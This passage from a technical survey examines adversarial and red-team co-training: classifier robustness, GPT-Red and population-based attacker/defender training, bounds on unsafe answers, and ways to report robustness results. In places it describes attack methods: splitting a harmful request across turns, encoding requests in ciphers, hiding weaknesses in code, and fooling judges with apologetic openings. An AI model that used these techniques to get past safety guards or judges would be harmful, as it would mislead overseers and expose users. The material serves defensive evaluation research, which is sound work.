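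WGAN-GP on the mixture ended at an unstable point, where some eigenvalues had negative real parts, yet it performed about as well as the stable runs. These findings led Berard and colleagues to question whether a GAN needs to reach an equilibrium. A robustness guarantee is a stricter standard than a good image score, because it depends on what the best attacker could still do.

### Two kinds of overfitting in classifiers

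We can show without a training run that adversarially training a classifier is not a monotone game, because the loss is convex in the attack even when the model has a single weight. Training runs can show whether the search for a robust model is working. Two well-known failures that look like problems with the game may have simpler causes.

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented robust overfitting in 2020. On CIFAR10, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell by several percentage points, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Stopping training at the peak did about as well as many of the more elaborate training methods of the time. Later remedies include averaging the weights over the run, training against small perturbations of the weights, and adding more data.

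The same pattern can occur in a strongly monotone problem. Suppose the training loss is (w − 1)²/2, the test loss is (w − 0.6)²/2, and gradient descent starts at w = 0. The test loss falls from 0.18 to 0 as w reaches 0.6, then rises towards 0.08 as w approaches 1. It rises even though the optimiser converges to the training solution, because the two losses have different minima. Robust overfitting alone therefore doesn't support the link that *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* proposes between it and the cycles Balcan and colleagues found in linear classifiers.

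**Catastrophic overfitting** occurs when the inner loop uses a one-step attack to save compute. Within a few hundred updates, the model can lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy against the one-step attack rises. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack, and it failed completely against PGD.

Here the attacker fails to maximise the loss, which can happen even when its problem is concave. Suppose the loss as a function of the attack is −(δ − 0.2)² on [−1, 1]. A full-sized uphill step from δ = 0 lands at δ = 1, where the loss is −0.64, lower than the −0.04 at the start. A one-step attack is reliable only if the loss is close to linear over the permitted set. Remedies include starting the attack from a random point, penalising the model when its input gradients point in different directions within the permitted set, and stopping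 training when a multi-step attack starts to succeed. Using a multi-step attack in the inner loop usually avoids the problem but takes more compute.

Measuring the robust loss in three ways helps to separate these causes:

| Cause | Training data, training attack | Training data, strong attack | Test data, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | low | low | high |
| Weak inner attack | low | high | high |
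| Cycling between the players | rises and falls | rises and falls | rises and falls |

### Stable self-play in GPT-Red

The evidence from language models is mostly success rates. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI rewards an attacker for making a defender fail, and rewards the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. In controlled runs with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a new approach, then dipped as the defender learned to resist it. *GPT-Red* calls this training "healthy and stable".

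A cycle would also produce rises and dips. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors can beat the latest opponent every time and make no progress. Pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training helps distinguish a cycle from real progress, because in a cycle some later attackers would do worse against older defenders. OpenAI made this comparison and found that later attackers did better against nearly all defender checkpoints, which points to progress rather than a cycle.

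Progress of this kind is also a sign that the earlier attackers were not at equilibrium, because they could still improve against the defenders they faced. A direct check would be to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it. In a zero-sum game, the new attacker's extra success would be a lower bound on the duality gap, but many of the rewards in *GPT-Red* are asymmetric.

In OpenAI's preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each defender. With several defenders, the attacker's best response depends on which one it faces. Stable training against a population is therefore weak evidence about whether training one pair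 would be stable.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a suite of past defenders, using about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. In a held-out red-teaming exercise, its attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which it had helped to harden. On held-out sets of strong attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. A best-responding attacker would do at least as well as GPT-Red in each of these settings, so the results give only an upper bound on the defender's robustness.

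### One pair or a population?

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in code security. Attackers submit code changes, some of which hide a known type of weakness, and defenders review them. The reward depends on running the code. An attacker gets no reward unless its change builds, passes the tests, completes a development task and, when a weakness is required, contains one that is exploitable. The attacker therefore cannot win just by making the defender wrong, and the game is not zero-sum.

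Pahwa and colleagues give two reasons for using populations instead of a single attacker-defender pair. A single pair collapses onto one strategy, and then both sides stop learning. The defender's training reward also keeps rising after the attacker has stopped improving, so a rising reward could mean either that the defender is progressing or that the attacker has stalled.

The two-prompt game from red-team co-training shows how the reward can be misleading. Suppose the attacker gets stuck on prompt 1 and the defender learns to refuse it. The defender's score rises from −1 to 0, whether or not it has learned anything about prompt 2. If it still answers prompt 2 unsafely, an attacker that switched to that prompt would bring the score back to −1.

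The method trains four attackers and four defenders, all small add-ons to one shared model. Each side trains against a frozen committee from the other side. Every 50 rounds, a tournament replaces the weakest member, judged on performance and how much its strategy differs from the others'. The table gives one defender's balanced accuracy (guessing would score 50%) on four applications excluded from its training.

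| Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.3% |
| Defender against a frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4% |
| Populations without replacement or a diversity score | 63.6% |
| Full method | 64.8% |

With the full method, 1 of 12 runs collapsed. When replacement and the diversity score were removed, 5 of 12 collapsed, and the attackers covered an average of 3.2 of the six strategy dimensions, down from 5.4. A run counted as collapsed if, for example, the defender accepted almost everything or almost nothing, or the attackers all converged on one strategy. These counts are for populations, not the single pair, whose lower accuracy is consistent with collapse but could have other causes.

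Pahwa and colleagues also found that attackers evaded the current defenders about 14% of the time over 1,000 rounds, with no significant trend. A flat rate could mean that the players had reached equilibrium, that both had stalled, or that both were improving at the same pace. They cannot both have stalled for the whole run, because the attackers' evasion of the initial defender rose from 19% to 37% and the defenders' accuracy against the initial attacker rose from 62% to 89%. The researchers conclude that the two sides were in an arms race, which would mean that training had not reached equilibrium.

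A version of the method for jailbreaks gives a clearer comparison over time. The table shows how often attackers got past the guard, a model that screens prompts, and obtained a harmful answer.

| Attacker | Guard | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final | At 25% of training | 38.2% |
| Final | At 50% of training | 31.5% |
| Final | Trained against a frozen attacker | 18.6% |
| Final | Final | 9.3% |
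| At 50% of training | Final | 6.4% |
| At 25% of training | Final | 5.1% |

The final guard resists older attackers better than it resists the newest one, so it has not lost its earlier defences, as it might have if training had cycled. A guard trained against a frozen attacker let through twice as many of the final attacker's prompts as the co-trained guard did. In AdvGame, too, training against a learning attacker cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by about half.

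For code, the comparison between checkpoints is harder to interpret. Pahwa and colleagues considered counting pairs of checkpoints in which neither is better against every opponent, as a possible sign of a cycle. They found that noise alone would be expected to produce this result in about 14 of 15 pairs. A test for cycles therefore needs many attempts per pairing and a comparison with chance.

### Why attackers lose variety

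Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that GRPO co-training makes attacks less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the effect in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a small Phi-4 defender. In each iteration the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received reward only for success. The defender trained after every second attacker update.

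Tava measured diversity by converting attacks on the same request into vectors and averaging the distances between them. After 24 attacker updates, the three attackers kept 61% to 63% of their initial diversity, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks also grew longer, which lowers the distances. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers kept 68% to 72% of their initial diversity.

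A shrinking range of attacks might seem to be a product of the contest between the players. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with three further runs, one of which kept the defender frozen:

| Run | Diversity kept after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 89% | 55% |
| Frozen defender | 50% | 52% |
| Co-trained, half the attacker's learning rate | 99.5% | 71% |

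The attacker lost variety sooner against a frozen defender than against one that adapted. Training against a frozen defender is an ordinary one-player problem, so the loss of variety cannot be evidence of cycling or any other interaction between the players.

It isn't evidence of non-monotonicity either. The attacker's KL-penalised problem over policies has the same kind of unique solution as in AdvGame, with each attack weighted by exp(success rate/β). Tava used β = 0.005. If two attacks start out equally likely and one succeeds 5 percentage points more often, the solution favours it by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. In these runs, attacks that shared the most common opening words succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than the rest from about the seventh iteration. An attacker that solved its problem exactly would therefore use a far narrower range of attacks than the attackers Tava observed.

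Tava likewise traces the narrowing to a reward that counts only success. From the first iteration on, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks, and the objective had no term that rewarded variety. The experiment did not change the reward, so this explanation is untested. The timing is also uncertain because each condition had only one run. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, but their diversity differed by 16 percentage points at the second.

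The co-trained defender is another example of how little we can learn about equilibrium from a training metric. From round 8 of 12, it favoured the answer it was trained to prefer over the rejected one more strongly than the untrained model did, on all of the last 20 training pairs of each update. Yet over the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks succeeded against it. The defender was far from solving its side of the game, perhaps because each update took only about 12 optimiser steps.

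The three runs in the earlier study also ended with different mixes of strategies. The most common strategy in the first run accounted for 79% of that run's successful attacks, but only 63% in the second run and 32% in the third. These differences don't establish that one game had three separate solutions, because each run trained on its own set of 96 requests and was therefore a different game. Training also stopped after Tava had seen the diversity results, when the mixes may still have been changing. Even exact solutions of a monotone game could differ in this way, since an unregularised red-team game can have many equilibrium attackers.

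## What may be claimed about robustness after min-max training?

Training runs rarely show that the players have reached an equilibrium, so a realistic claim has to assume only that their policies are close to one. In the zero-sum red-team game, a bound on unsafe answers follows directly from the duality gap. How useful the bound is depends on how the game scores safe answers, and the bound applies only to the attacks, judge and penalties that define the game.

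### From the duality gap to unsafe answers

In the scoring used for the Self-RedTeam theorem, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and between 0 and 1 for any other safe answer. Suppose the attacker ρ and the defender π have a duality gap of g under this scoring.

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against ρ, so the best response to ρ scores at least 0.
2. The gap is that best score minus the lowest score any attacker can force on π. No attacker can therefore push π below −g.
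3. One permitted attacker always sends the same prompt x. The expected score of π on x is therefore at least −g, for every permitted x.

Let u be the probability of an unsafe answer to x, and s the highest score a safe answer can earn. The expected score on x is at most −u + (1 − u)s, which gives

u ≤ (s + g)/(1 + s).

If safe answers earn exactly 0, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most g. If safe answers can earn up to 1, that chance can reach (1 + g)/2. For example, suppose the attacker always sends a prompt whose best answer is a refusal, and the defender refuses. On a second prompt, the defender is unsafe with probability (1 + g)/2 and otherwise gives a helpful answer worth 1, so its expected score is −g. The attacker could gain g by switching to the second prompt, and the defender could gain nothing by changing its answers, so the gap is g. Even at g = 0, half of the answers to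 the second prompt are unsafe.

The limit is much tighter if every permitted prompt has a safe answer that scores 1. The best response to ρ then scores 1, so the expected score on every prompt is at least 1 − g, and u is at most g/2.

| Gap g | Safe answers earn 0 | Safe answers earn up to 1 | Every prompt has a safe answer worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 51% | 1% |
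| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |

A developer who rewards helpfulness in training can still evaluate the finished defender with a score that assigns 0 to every safe answer. Under that score, an optimal attacker would achieve exactly the unsafe rate on the worst prompt.

### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

To claim a limit on unsafe answers, we need an upper bound on the gap, but searching for attacks gives only a lower bound. If a newly trained attacker lowers the defender's score from −0.01 to −0.03, the gap is at least 0.02, but it could be close to 1.

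Suppose there are a million permitted prompts, and the defender responds safely to all but one, to which it always responds unsafely. An attacker that tries 10,000 prompts at random has a 1% chance of finding that one. If none of the attempts produces an unsafe response, the developer can be 95% confident that the average unsafe rate over random prompts is below about 0.03%. This bound is valid for average risk, but the true duality gap could still be 1.

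The residual bound for strongly monotone games doesn't require a search for an opponent, but it doesn't apply to network weights. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that passed their original tests, using new attacks designed for each one.

### Limits of a solved game

Even an exact equilibrium applies only to the game the developers specified, including its limits on which attacks are allowed. For example, a defender that is optimal when the attacker can send only one message answers questions that are harmless separately. An attacker who could send two messages might split a harmful request into two such questions and get both answered.

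Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, and its results show such a gap. For Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues report that training halved PAIR's success rate, from 21.8% to 10.8%, but reduced that of the multi-turn X-Teaming attack only from 76% to 66%. *MAGIC* reports that the success rate of the WildGuardTest benchmark's adversarial prompts against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, while X-Teaming's fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

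If the judge rates harmful answers as safe whenever they open with an apology, such answers can be optimal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The paper's audit compared judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. This is a hard test because it leaves out the many refusals that any judge would recognise. Because the audit covered only flagged answers, it mainly shows how attack success rates can be too high. It did not measure how often judges miss harmful answers, which matters more for a safety claim. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) is more relevant here because it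 finds that attackers can manipulate judges, and that how easily they can do so depends on the judge model and its prompt template.

Liu and colleagues argue that their gains are not specific to the judge used in training. Training with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, their usual judge, improved 8 of 11 safety metrics, even though WildGuard did the scoring. This is evidence against overfitting to one judge, but judges can share mistakes. In the audit, when three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

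Published numbers also shift with the judge. For the original Qwen2.5-7B model on WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 86.4% using WildGuard as the judge, while *MAGIC* reports 70.1% using Qwen3Guard. On WildGuardTest, Liu and colleagues report the lower rate, 30.3% compared with 36.5% in *MAGIC*. The two set-ups may also differ in ways other than the judge.

With a KL penalty, neither player can use an output that its reference policy never produces. If the reference attacker never writes in a certain cipher, prompts in that cipher have no weight in the solution, so the solution doesn't constrain how the defender answers them. If the reference defender almost always answers a prompt unsafely, the defender may still answer it unsafely at the unique solution.

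Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam from the standard Llama-3.1-8B and from a version with its safety training removed, using each starting model as its own reference. After training, adversarial HarmBench prompts succeeded 14.4% of the time against the model that started from the standard version and 22.1% against the other. The penalty weight β was only 0.01, and with a weight that small the solution over policies would be safe for almost any starting model. The difference therefore probably arose because training did not reach the solution, rather than because of the penalty.

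In the earlier example, a regularisation strength of β = 0.1 left an unsafe rate of 4.3%. Reducing the rate to 0.01% would take β = 0.062. The regularised game's gap is zero at both solutions, so it can't be used as g in the limit on unsafe answers.

In a nearly solved regularised game, the defender can do even worse on rare prompts. Suppose the reference attacker writes a certain prompt once in a billion attempts and earns 1 for an unsafe answer. With β = 0.1, the optimal attacker sends it at most e¹⁰ times as often, or about 0.002% of the time. A defender that always answers this prompt unsafely could gain at most about 0.00002 by answering it safely, so a gap of 0.00002 does not rule out a prompt on which the defender fails every time.

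### When the players optimise a stand-in for the error

Adversarial training of classifiers also optimises a different quantity from the one in the final robustness claim. The claim is about classification error, but both players optimise cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class). Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that substituting cross-entropy for classification error "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers".

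Replacing the error with a suitably scaled cross-entropy works for the defender. The cross-entropy is never lower than the error, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the error. The attacker, however, needs to raise the error itself, and raising the upper bound may not do that.

Their example is a linear classifier with three classes. For an input (x₁, x₂), the class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The original input is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the attacker may move it by a distance of up to 0.8.

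| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | correct |
| (0, 0.8), which maximises cross-entropy | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

With three classes, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy exactly can fail to cause an error even though a successful attack exists. This happens when making the classifier unsure between all three classes raises cross-entropy the most, while an error only requires one wrong class to score higher than the right one. It can't happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the difference between the two scores.

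A low worst-case cross-entropy still limits how often attacks can succeed, so "voids all guarantees" is too strong. When a classifier gives a wrong answer, it has assigned the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the true worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.07 over the data, attacks can succeed on at most about 10% of examples. However, a high worst-case cross-entropy does not imply that a successful attack exists, and the classifier with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy may not have the lowest error under attack.

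### BETA and its results

Robey and colleagues give the players different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. The attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The classifier makes an error exactly when this margin is positive, so an attacker that finds the maximum also finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the attacked input.

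Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works in three steps:

1. For each wrong class, start a separate perturbation.
2. Move each perturbation by gradient steps that raise its own class's margin, projecting back onto the permitted set.
3. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

CIFAR10 has ten classes, so BETA runs nine attacks per image, one for each incorrect class. BETA removes the error caused by using the wrong objective, but error from an incomplete search can remain because gradient steps on a deep network can miss the largest margin.

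Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 and tested them with five attacks. Each attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so the table reports each model's lowest accuracy under any of the five. The best checkpoint is the one that performed best on held-out data during training. TRADES and MART are two established variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack, last checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
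|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.4% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.2% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA's advantage is mostly at the last checkpoint, where the other methods have lost between 2 and 4 percentage points to robust overfitting and BETA has lost almost nothing. Stopping the other methods early removes most of the difference. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong objective. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because BETA also trains against the strongest of nine attacks per image and uses much more computation.

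When used to test existing models, BETA was nearly as strong as AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR10 models, BETA's estimates of accuracy under attack were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran 5.11 times faster on average. An existing targeted attack, APGD-T, did as well as or slightly better than BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps. Targeting each wrong class separately therefore seems to matter more than the details of BETA.

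Later theory restores some guarantees for ordinary adversarial training with two classes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds a classifier's excess error under attack in terms of its excess worst-case training loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. For some non-convex losses, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess loss on any data. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, the proportional bound also requires one label to remain more probable than the other by a fixed margin under an optimal attack. A weaker bound holds whenever minimising the loss also minimises the error under attack. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* links this condition to the uniqueness of the best robust classifier.

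Frank's counterexample for convex losses shows that, without uniqueness, a classifier can have nearly minimal worst-case loss and still not be robust. Both classes are equally common and spread evenly over a ball of radius ε, and the attacker can move any input by ε. Take a classifier whose score is slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is slightly negative. Its worst-case loss gets arbitrarily close to the minimum as its scores approach zero. But the attacker can move every positive example to the centre and leave the negative ones where they are, so the classifier is always wrong, while one that always gives the same answer would be wrong only half the time.

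These bounds assume an exact worst-case loss and compare a classifier with the best of all possible functions, so they don't certify a particular trained network. They also don't cover BETA, and Robey (2024) leaves its convergence and sample complexity as open questions in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

### Does safety depend on which equilibrium training finds?

In a zero-sum game, it does not, as long as safety means the worst-case score. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two saddle points of f, with x as the minimiser's choice. Each player's choice is a best response to its partner, so

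f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₁, y₁).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its values are equal, and (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are also saddle points. A defender from any saddle point therefore gives the same guarantee against every permitted attacker. If a saddle point exists and two approximate equilibria have gaps g₁ and g₂, swapping their attackers gives pairs whose gaps are each at most g₁ + g₂.

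Uniqueness matters more for reproducibility. In the earlier two-prompt game, equilibrium defenders had unsafe rates anywhere from 0 to 1/3 on one prompt, so an audit of one training run doesn't apply to the next, even if both runs reached an equilibrium.

In non-zero-sum games, safety can depend on which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose the attacker can write requests in plain text or encoded text, and the defender can learn to read only plain text or both. The first number in each cell is the attacker's success rate, which it tries to raise. The second is the defender's overall reward, which also depends on how well it serves harmless requests in the same format.

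| | Defender reads plain text only | Defender also decodes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes plain text | 10%, 2 | 10%, 1 |
| Attacker writes in code | 0%, 0 | 20%, 1 |

An attacker sending plain-text requests to a plain-text defender is an equilibrium, and so is an attacker sending coded requests to a defender that decodes them, but attacks succeed twice as often in the second. Combining strategies from the two equilibria may not give another equilibrium. If the attacker sends coded requests to a plain-text defender, each player would gain by switching. When equilibria can differ in this way, a developer with a proof of uniqueness, such as the one for AdvGame's regularised policies, knows which success rate to expect if training solves the game.

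Robey and colleagues' formulation has a milder version of this problem. Two attacks can have the same margin but different cross-entropies, so the loss that the defender minimises can depend on how the attacker breaks ties.

### Certificates for one fixed model

A robustness certificate directly bounds the worst case of one finished model, without any argument that training reached an equilibrium. The bound holds regardless of how developers trained the model, whether the game had a saddle point, or whether another run would have produced the same weights.

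In the three-class example, we can prove robustness to small perturbations at (0, −1) without searching for attacks. The correct class leads each of the others by 1 there, and moving the input by a distance d shrinks either lead by at most √2·d, so no perturbation shorter than 1/√2 (about 0.71) can change the predicted class. This certificate covers a perturbation budget of 0.7 but not 0.8, where an attack does exist.

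For a deep network, the same argument needs a limit L on how fast each score can change. If the correct class leads by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(2L) changes the answer. The known values of L are often far too high, so a failed certificate usually doesn't settle whether the network is robust at that input. Attacks and certificates bound the worst case from opposite sides.

Randomisation can give better bounds. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved one in 2019 for a classifier that takes a majority vote over many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each copy has at least a 90% chance of being assigned to the winning class, no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the vote.

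Language models are harder to certify than image models. A small change to an image's pixels usually preserves what it shows, but a small change to a prompt can reverse its meaning, and a complete paraphrase can preserve it. A developer could check every prompt on a finite list, but adding just three arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10¹⁵ variants of each prompt. The result would also depend on the judge used to score the model's responses.

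### What a report should state

Without a certificate, a robustness claim rests on attacks that failed. Four details let a reader judge how much those failures mean:

- **The result of a fresh attacker trained against the frozen model.** The attacker from co-training may have stalled or adapted to older defenders. The report should show the new attacker's success rate over its own training, because a rate that is still rising at the end understates the risk.
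- **Several seeds for both players.** If a fresh attacker has a 30% chance of discovering a serious weakness, one run will probably miss it, while five runs find it 83% of the time. For a worst-case claim, the highest success rate matters more than the average. Several defender seeds show whether the training method gives consistent results or one run was lucky.
- **Attacks from outside the training class.** These include conversations over several turns, unreadable text and attacks that use the model's weights. GPT-Red's own attacks rarely succeeded against the model it had helped to harden, while other strong attacks succeeded much more often.
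- **The attacker's budget.** This covers the number of attempts, queries and training steps, the length of prompts and the attacker's access to the model. *MAGIC* counts an X-Teaming attack as successful if any of ten strategies works, which gives the 85.4% above. The share of individual attack prompts that worked was 43.0%. Both figures describe the same defender.

A high defence rate should also be compared with a baseline. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that tests attackers against separate defences, such as filters, placed around a shared target model. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 100%, but the target model had declined all thirty attacks by itself, so the rate attributable to the defence was 0%. A report on co-training should likewise include results for the same fresh attackers against the original model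 and against one trained on fixed attacks.

Finally, the report should name the judge and compare a sample of its verdicts with human labels. Shen and colleagues avoid some of the uncertainty by planting invented secrets in the target model, so the judge can tell a real leak from one the model made up. Where no such check exists, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. In one of its comparisons, this correction moved an attack based on repeated sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed, so to support a safety claim, people should also check a sample of the answers the judge called safe.
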